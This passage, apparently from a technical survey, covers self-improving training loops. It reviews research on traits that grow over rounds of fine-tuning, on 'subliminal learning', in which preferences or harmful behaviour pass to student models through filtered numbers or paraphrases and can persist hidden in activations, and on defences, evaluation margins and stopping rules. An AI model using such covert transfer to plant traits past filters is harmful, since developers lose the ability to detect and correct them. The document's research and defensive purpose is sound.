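*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unwanted behaviour grows over repeated rounds of training. The researchers gave text-only models one of seven traits, such as flattery or superstitious optimism, and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. With supervised fine-tuning, which restarted from the original weights each round, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. In one set of 270 runs, only 12 showed a trait growing by at least 15 points out of 100.

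Results differed with preference training, where each round treated the latest model's answers as better than the original model's. The traits often grew from round to round, sometimes to an extreme, when training continued from the latest weights, but this growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original weights. Restarted training moves the model towards its predecessor but does little to push it further, whereas continued training starts at the predecessor's level and pushes the model further in the same direction.

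Some multimodal loops, such as Panel of Peers, also continue preference training from the latest weights. They rank answers by quality instead of by age, so a trait should grow only if the judges rank answers with that trait higher. For example, a judge that ranks long or confident answers higher would push the model towards such answers.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that have no visible connection to it. Their main experiment has four steps:

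1. A language model, the teacher, receives an instruction to love cats, or fine-tuning with the same effect.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers.
3. A filter removes every reply that contains anything other than numbers.
4. The student, a fresh copy of the original model, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies. It never sees the instruction.

The student then names cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but less consistent in Qwen2.5-7B. Cloud and colleagues also passed on harmful behaviour this way, using numbers, code or written reasoning. These language-model experiments used only text.

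The numbers can pass on a trait because the change that makes the teacher favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it writes. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in small Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must matter more in OLMo.

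### Why the starting weights matter

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is a, and the number it writes is a + b. Fine-tuning the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 1, which also changes the number it writes from 0 to 1. A student with the same starting weights then trains to write 1. Training raises a and b equally, to 0.5 each, so the student acquires half of the teacher's preference from the number alone.

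In a different model, the number might be b − a. Training that model to write 1 would raise b to 0.5 and lower a to −0.5, so its preference for owls would fall.

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, give the general version. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + εΔ, where θ₀ is the shared start, Δ is the direction of the teacher's fine-tuning and ε is its size. If training changes the student's weights by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

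‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

A small update therefore brings the student closer to the teacher if it points even partly in the direction Δ. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough imitation step on any training data cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait, as measured by the teacher's training loss.

Many loops meet this condition. In a loop that restarts from the original weights, the previous model generates the data and the original model trains on it, as in Cloud and colleagues' experiment. Restarting discards the previous model's weights, but training on its data can bring back part of its trait. In a loop that continues from the latest weights, the new model has the trait from the start.

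Abilities can pass between models in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model trained to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. A copy of the teacher's original model got better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, though it was still far worse than the teacher. A student from a different model family did not improve, scoring 9.8% before training and 9.5% after.

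*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary. Tang and colleagues found exceptions, but the effect was much weaker. They compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students. The last column counts only the students whose preference exceeded that of every control:

| Teacher and student (Pythia, text-only) | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
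|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small LoRA adapter, but Tang and colleagues found it in a 160-million-parameter model with all weights trained. This matters for loops such as EvoLMM and *Ask, Solve, Generate*, which train adapters.

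### Tests with images

Hatami and colleagues tested subliminal learning in vision-language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained a teacher to choose pictures of a particular animal, then gave it the unrelated task of counting the shapes in an image and writing eight numbers from a range that depended on the count. With three or four shapes, for example, the numbers had to be between 25 and 49. One student trained on these numbers, and a control student trained on numbers that an unbiased teacher wrote for the same images.

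The largest effect was for pandas in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Given six pictures of different animals, the student chose the panda 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the control. The gap grew from 3.2 points with 512 training examples to 9.9 with 8,000, although the larger sets also meant more training steps. The gap was only 1.6 points when the teacher sampled its numbers at random instead of always writing the most probable ones. Preferences for facial features, such as beards, transferred more weakly, and most of those results were within the margin of error.

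Training on text can also affect how a model handles images. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on numbers generated by a teacher model instructed to love cats. They then used the copies to process requests for Qwen-Image, an image generator. For the request "My favorite cute creature", the share of pictures with cats rose by 8.9 percentage points. Preferences for colours and art styles hardly affected the pictures.

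Teachers instructed to hate cats also led to more pictures of cats, so the topic passed on more readily than the attitude. A similar effect is plausible in unified models such as BAGEL, where the same weights read text and process requests for images.

### Ten generations of numbers

In these experiments, researchers deliberately gave the teacher its trait. In an ordinary loop, the trait would first have to arise by accident or through the reward, and hidden transfer could then preserve it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how long a trait lasts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, to mention owls whenever someone asked it to choose an animal. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers generated by its predecessor.

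The first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. These figures come from three chains. Vo and colleagues chose two of them because most of the teacher's replies passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait sooner.

A model could also carry the trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt, a text that precedes every conversation, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. But their activations still differed from the original model's in the direction of the teacher's. Adding this difference to the original model's activations, at the strongest setting tested, made that model mention owls in 19% of its answers on average across the three chains, even without the system prompt.

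### Defences and what they leave open

| Defence | Main use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay data that include refusals | Fading | Rewards that still favour a shortcut, and traits nobody thought to counter |
| A penalty for departing from a fixed reference model | Fading and the growth of shortcuts | Shortcuts the reference already takes, and hidden traits that need only a small change |
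| Safety tests in every round | Detecting known problems, whatever their cause | Behaviour that the tests don't cover or trigger |
| Filtering by an unrelated model | Shortcuts and visibly bad examples | Fading, and traits hidden in the examples it accepts |

The evidence for replay data is indirect. Shao and colleagues gave one model extra safety training after its loop, which raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) retrained text-only models that had learned to give harmful answers, and good answers to almost any single type of task were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers close to zero. Both experiments repaired damage afterwards, so neither tested whether mixing refusals into every round would prevent it.

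A reference penalty usually changes the training objective to

reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where KL measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference must stay fixed. Roe and colleagues' preference training also held each model close to a reference, but in the continued runs this was the latest model at the start of each round, and the traits still grew. Such a penalty limits each round's change but not the total.

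The usual penalty also compares outputs only on the training examples, which may not include any harmful requests. Liu, Fu and Ho instead penalised changes to the 1.2% to 1.8% of internal features that they had linked to refusal in the original model. Refusal stayed above 95%, and reasoning improved about as much as without the penalty. A separate safety reward protected refusal less well and slowed the improvement in reasoning. The model trained with the penalty may still refuse too often, since they report only that it turned down fewer than 18% of harmless requests. They also give the penalty's strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

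Testing refusals in every round should catch a gradual decline like the one in Absolute Zero, but a test with the wrong system prompt would have missed the owl preference. Askin and colleagues found that harmful behaviour passed most strongly to tasks like those on which the teacher had learned it, so a test made up only of requests for advice could miss harmful summaries.

Inspecting the weights can help when nobody knows which behaviour to test for. Amjith and colleagues converted each student's weight changes into related words, and these words identified the hidden trait in nearly every case. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares the weight changes caused by several datasets from one teacher. The part due to a hidden trait stays nearly the same across datasets, while the parts due to the tasks vary.

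Filtering is weakest against hidden transfer. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model biased towards dolphins paraphrased ordinary text, and strict filters kept only the faithful paraphrases. Training on them still raised the preference for dolphins by 19.1 points, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted that preference. Using an unrelated model as the filter would probably not solve this, because the accepted examples would keep the teacher's wording. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing the data did not reliably stop the transfer either. All of these tests used only text.

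Judging by Tang and colleagues' results with numbers, hidden transfer should be weaker when an unrelated model writes the data, although that model may have its own faults. Using an unrelated model may not help in loops where it scores every word the student writes, because Tang and colleagues found no consistent difference between related and unrelated teachers in this kind of training.

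## Measuring a loop and deciding when to stop

A model can score higher after a round for reasons that have little to do with self-improvement. It has had more training, it may have learned the expected answer format, and its developers may have tried several versions and reported the best one. Judging a round therefore requires evidence that the new model is better than the previous one and that the data the previous model generated caused the improvement.

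### Comparing one round with the last

Developers need separate examples for training, for choosing between versions of the model, and for a test that they leave untouched until the end. *TeachRSI2* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divided its data this way for a system that alternates between training a vision-language model and revising its harness, the instructions and tools around the model. Every crop or rotation of an image stayed in the same set as the original, so that a crop of a test photograph couldn't end up in the training data.

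The test questions also have to stay the same from round to round. If the loop selects its own tasks, its score could rise just because the tasks got easier. The seed model may also have been trained on a public benchmark's questions before the loop began. Jiang cites a model that scored 43.6% on MMMU without the images, 17.9 points above the language model it was built on. Running a test without its images can reveal this problem, and writing new questions avoids it.

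The judge that scores the test should have had no part in choosing the training data. In their survey, Deng and colleagues found that scores inflate when the same judge, or a closely related one, is used for both. Even an independent judge can be inaccurate. Jiang reports that GenEval scores differ from human judgements by up to 17.7 points, although an error that affects two models equally would cancel out when they are compared.

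A gain in accuracy can also be due to chance. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions rises from 60% to 62%, with the new model answering 60 questions correctly that the old one got wrong, and getting 40 wrong that the old one got right. Because both models answered the same questions, the margin of error for the difference is just under 2 points, so the gain is just large enough to be convincing. If the two scores were independent, the margin would be about 4.3 points. He, Peng and colleagues calculate such margins by resampling their test tasks 10,000 times.

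These margins don't account for the randomness of training, so developers should also repeat the round with different random seeds. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, trained each of their text-only models five times and found that the average score across seven benchmarks had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points, so a half-point gain from a single run is weak evidence of improvement.

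### Did recursion cause the gain?

To measure how much recursion contributes, developers can train three copies of the latest model for the same number of steps, one on the original training data, one on data from the seed model, and one on data from the latest model. Suppose they gain 0.6, 1.3 and 2.0 points, respectively. Extra training then accounts for 0.6 points, and using generated data adds 0.7. The remaining 0.7 points come from having the latest model generate the data, which is recursion's contribution. If the loop restarts from the original weights each round, all three copies would start from those weights instead.

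Reusing the first round's examples as the second copy takes the least compute, but the model has already trained on them, so repetition may hurt its performance. Having the seed model generate new examples avoids this problem. The chart loop's single-diagnosis control did this, and its results suggested that recursion added little.

Giving the loop and the control the same number of training steps doesn't equalize their total time, because the loop also has to collect data. In Panel of Peers, collecting the data took far longer than training, so a control given the same total time could train for much longer. The loop and the control must also get the same number of attempts at each test task. Jiang describes a benchmark on which extra attempts alone raised a screen-operating agent's success rate by 14.9 points.

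Similar controls can test other parts of a loop. Jiang reports another comparison from the chart loop, in which training on the better of two images, as rated by the frozen starting model, added 0.5 points. Training on program-verified charts for the same requests and number of steps added 8.6 points, so the verifier accounted for most of the gain.

Three further checks can reveal damage before it affects the main score:

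- **Abilities outside the loop:** the same tests of general knowledge, reading text and refusing harmful requests after every round.
- **Variety:** several measures of the questions, images and answers, including the number of topics.
- **Label accuracy:** a random sample from each round, checked by people or by a model outside the loop. With 200 examples and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about 6 points.

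### MM-DataLoop's 34 rounds

*MM-DataLoop* (Peng, Ju and colleagues, 2026) searched for a better training dataset over 34 rounds, far more than most published loops run. Each round trained a new LoRA adapter on the original Qwen3.5-0.8B, so weight changes did not accumulate, and only the data recipe and the lessons from earlier rounds carried over.

In each round, the team tested a model, sorted its errors into types such as wrong format or unsupported claims, and planned a change to the data. They built the new dataset, trained on it, and recorded what they learned as rules for later rounds. Researchers and language models planned the changes together. A teacher model, by default the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B, wrote new examples and checked labels, so the small model did not generate its own training data.

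The score is the average over MMBench, ChartQA, MMMU, MathVista and RealWorldQA:

| Round | Main change to the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (original model) | 57.72 |
| 2 | 30,000 long captions added | 44.70 |
| 5 | New mix of general and mathematical examples | 57.97 |
| 17 | Eight groups of mathematical examples left out | 62.04 |
| 23 | Examples with suspected wrong labels removed | 62.46 |
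| 29 | 9,967 suspect science questions removed | 62.95 |
| 33 | Some images enlarged | 63.04 |
| 34 | More images enlarged | 62.62 |

The long captions in round 2 lowered the scores for short answers, but the damage didn't last because every round started from the original model. In another failure, a quality score rated 82.6% of 192,000 mathematical examples as poor, apparently because their answers were short. Removing the lowest-rated group lowered the average by 0.64 points.

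Choosing the data carefully helped on these benchmarks. Training on the full pool of about 497,000 examples gave an average score of 60.10. Round 29 reached 62.95 with 141,000 examples and a third as many training steps, so its higher score did not come from extra training.

The improvement was uneven. MMBench rose from 55.11 to 73.54 by round 33, more than two thirds of the total gain, while MMMU and MathVista each fell by about half a point. In round 29, scores rose by an average of 3.68 points across four groups of multiple-choice questions but fell by 2.14 across five groups with free-form or numerical answers. The model may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than at understanding images.

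### Selection bias

Peng and colleagues used the same five benchmarks to plan the changes, compare the recipes and report the result, so the best score overstates how good its recipe is.

The three best recipes, from rounds 29, 32 and 33, scored within 0.09 points of one another. The team also made three versions of round 29 that replaced its filter with random deletion of the same number of examples. These scored 62.93, 62.87 and 62.42, with a standard deviation of 0.276 points. The top three recipes differ by less than that, so their ranking means little. Round 29's filter beat the best random deletion by only 0.02 points.

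Suppose eight recipes would each average 62.5 over many runs, but each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.276. The best of the eight scores will average about 62.9, because the largest of eight such errors is typically 1.42 standard deviations above zero. Reporting that score overstates the recipe's performance by about 0.4 points, even if every measurement is done properly. With 34 such recipes, the overstatement would be about 0.6 points. These figures are rough, since the actual recipes were not equally good and three random deletions give a poor estimate of the error.

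The team also compared eight rounds of their guided search with two random searches of eight recipes each. All three searches started from the round 23 recipe:

| Search | Best score | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided, rounds 24 to 31 | 62.95 | 62.13 | 0.53 |
| Random, with all types of change | 62.64 | 62.35 | 0.29 |
| Random, with types available before round 23 | 62.73 | 62.24 | 0.39 |

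Guided search found the best recipe, but its average score was the lowest. Its scores also varied the most, which makes an unusually high score more likely. Statistical tests showed no clear difference between the searches in either best or average score.

Seven of the eight guided recipes scored below round 23's 62.46, as did the averages of both random searches. Round 23 may have been lucky, since its score was the highest so far and a recipe with an unusually high score tends to do worse when measured again.

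Random error cannot account for the whole gain of 5.32 points. But the team also tailored the data to the benchmarks, for example by adding 1,600 chart calculations, after which the ChartQA score rose from 74.72 to 77.10. Testing on a sixth benchmark, unused until the end, would measure how much of the improvement carries over to other tasks. Retraining the best recipes with new seeds would help show which one, if any, is better.

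### Stopping at a plateau

The simplest stopping rule ends the loop when the score on held-out questions has not improved for a set number of rounds, then returns to the best model. Waiting only one round can end the loop too early. VisPlay's Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the self-trained judge each got worse in one round before reaching their best scores, and a rule that waits two rounds would have let both continue. The rule should also ignore gains smaller than the variation between seeds, because chance gains can keep the loop running after real improvement has stopped.

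### Rejecting a worse component

A gate tests each new component and keeps the old one unless the new one does better. He, Peng and colleagues test a new harness with the model unchanged, and a new model with the harness unchanged. This lets them reject a bad model update without losing an improvement to the harness. They also accept a shorter harness if the score does not fall.

Jiang describes a robot self-improvement loop that revised the harness rather than the model's weights. When the loop accepted every revision, the success rate fell from 40% to 0% over 20 rounds. With a gate to screen revisions, success on held-out tasks rose from 51% to 67%.

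A gate that accepts any increase in the measured score is subject to selection bias. Suppose ten successive updates have no effect, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The gate will accept some updates by luck, and the recorded score will rise by about 1.6 points on average. He, Peng and colleagues warn that repeated tests of this kind can adapt a system to the questions used for selection, so they measure the final result on different questions.

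A gate also misses any problem that its test doesn't cover. In the chart loop, Wang and colleagues required each new Inspector to be no worse than the previous one on any group of questions. The Inspector still became too lenient towards the Painter's drawings, which the test did not include.

### Learnable information gain

Wang, Li and colleagues try to predict the decline before the scores show it. Their measure, learnable information gain, estimates how much new material each round's data contain. For round t, the calculation has three steps:

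1. Fine-tune a small language model on the questions and answers from round t − 1.
2. Calculate its average loss per token on those data and on the data from round t. The loss is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability.
3. Subtract the first loss from the second.

If the small model has a loss of 1.2 on the old data and 1.5 on the new data, the gain is the difference, 0.3. If the new data only repeat the old, the gain is zero. The loop stops when the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds.

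The team ran six text-only loops for 15 rounds, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. All six improved, levelled off and then declined, and the information gain fell below its threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. The table compares the accuracy of the models that different stopping rules would select, with the round in brackets:

| Loop | No stopping rule | No held-out improvement for two rounds | Low information gain | Best model in hindsight |
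|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 28.93 (15) | 42.99 (4) | 42.99 (4) | 42.99 (4) |
| R-Zero | 44.32 (15) | 48.62 (10) | 47.86 (8) | 48.74 (9) |
| Average of six loops | 39.01 | 47.01 | 46.32 | 47.15 |

Either rule is much better than running all 15 rounds. The plateau rule selects slightly better models, but it needs held-out questions with known answers. It also has to run two rounds past the model it selects, and it takes nearly ten rounds in total on average, compared with just over six for the information-gain rule.

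The measure has an important blind spot, because new material can be wrong. A questioner that starts writing invalid questions of an unfamiliar kind could keep the information gain high while the labels get worse. A loss of variety can also offset new content. If the small model fits the old data exactly, the gain equals

KL(new data ‖ old data) + entropy of the new data − entropy of the old data

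A round that moves to new topics (a high KL term) but covers fewer of them (a fall in entropy) could therefore have a gain near zero.

Wang, Li and colleagues have not tested the measure on multimodal loops. A small language model processes only text, so it would miss a loop that generates the same questions about new images, or one whose generated images all begin to look alike.

### The gap to training on known answers

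When a loop stops improving a model, the model may still be far short of what it could learn. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured this gap by comparing training a text-only model on its own judgements with training it on known answers. They used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

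The model writes several answers to each puzzle and judges each answer several times. An answer counts as good if a large enough share of the verdicts call it correct, and as bad if the same share call it incorrect. The loop discards the others and trains on pairs of good and bad answers with DPO. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two to eight people:

| Training | Own judgements | Known answers |
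|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| One round on easy puzzles | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Easy puzzles, then harder ones | 44.8 | 53.3 |

Qi and colleagues report a gap of 8 to 13 points between training on the model's own judgements and training on known answers. The 13-point figure compares one round on the model's own judgements with two rounds on known answers. When the number of rounds is equal, the gap is 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two.

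They also report 44.1% after three rounds on the easy puzzles, but this is the best result from four settings of the required share of verdicts. With the share fixed at 0.6, the three rounds gave 40.7%, 43.3% and 42.5%. The apparent progress in the third round may therefore also reflect selection bias.

The gap was smaller for a larger model. Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8% when it revised its answers after its own criticism, and 53.6% with known answers. In a separate analysis, the loop made models more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but hardly changed the share of problems they could solve in 32 attempts. It mostly made them more reliable at problems they could already solve sometimes.

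Developers can use a similar comparison to decide what to do when a loop plateaus. After two rounds of training on its own judgements, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% if the next round used known answers, but at most 44.1% if it used the model's own judgements again. When the gap is like this, improving the verifier would probably help more than running the loop again.

### When published loops peaked

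The table lists when several loops reached their best overall score. For Marvo, it uses the individual benchmarks from the eight-round run.

| Loop | Rounds | Best round | Verifier | Start of the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILA² | 4 | 3 | None | A newly built model and the latest captions |
| Panel of Peers | 3 | 3 | Peer models | Latest weights |
| Self-trained judge | 4 | 4 | Pairs with an expected verdict | Latest weights |
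| OpenVLThinker | 3 | 3 | Known answers | Original weights |
| Chart loop | 3 | 3 | Program execution | Latest weights |
| Marvo | 8 | 5 or 6 on three of four benchmarks | The questioner's answer, filtered by the solver's agreement | Latest weights |
| MM-DataLoop | 34 | 33 | A larger model and benchmark scores | Original weights and the revised recipe |
| Qi and colleagues, fixed setting (text) | 3 | 2 | The model's own judgement | Latest weights |
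| Basic loop of Wang, Li and colleagues (text) | 15 | 4 | Known answers | Latest weights |
| R-Zero, run by Wang, Li and colleagues (text) | 15 | 9 | Majority vote | Latest weights |
| R-Zero, run by the R-Quest team (text) | 10 | 3 | Majority vote | Latest weights |
| R-Quest (text) | 10 | 10 | Majority vote and a validity check | Latest weights |

These results don't support a common limit on the number of useful rounds. Five of the loops did best in their final round, so they may not have peaked. A "round" can be anything from a few dozen updates to a complete retraining, and the benchmarks differ. Even R-Zero peaked in round 3 in one study and round 9 in another, although both used 4-billion-parameter models. A reliable verifier doesn't guarantee a late peak either, since the basic loop checked its answers against known ones and still peaked in round 4.

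### A worked decision

Suppose a vision-language model has just finished its fourth round of training on questions about photographs, with majority votes as labels. Each round continues from the latest weights. The main score has risen, but two other checks have fallen:

| Check | Round 3 | Round 4 | Margin of error for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 2,000 questions | 58.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 points |
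| Correct labels in a sample of 200 | 78% | 66% | 8.7 points |
| General knowledge, 1,000 questions | 51.0% | 48.8% | 1.9 points |

All three changes are larger than their margins of error. A second run with another seed gives almost the same results, and continued training on the original data raises the main score by only 0.4 points. The improvement and the damage are therefore both probably real.

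Continuing from round 4 would be a mistake because the model would generate the next round's labels, so its new errors could spread. A loop can keep improving for a while as label accuracy falls, as VisPlay's solver did. But in Marvo's long run, most of the benchmark scores eventually fell too.

The developers should return to the round 3 weights and find out which labels went wrong. Suppose 80 of the 200 questions sampled in each round ask for a count, and the labels for these fell from 75% correct to 45%, while the labels for the other 120 stayed at 80%. The developers can then remove the voted labels for counting questions or replace them with counts that people have checked. To address the loss of general knowledge, they can add replay data that includes general-knowledge questions with answers in the model's usual style.

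They then repeat round 4 with the new data and the same number of training steps. The loop can continue if the main score still rises, label accuracy returns to about 78%, and general knowledge stays near 51%. If the main score no longer rises, they should keep the round 3 model and look for a better verifier before trying another round.
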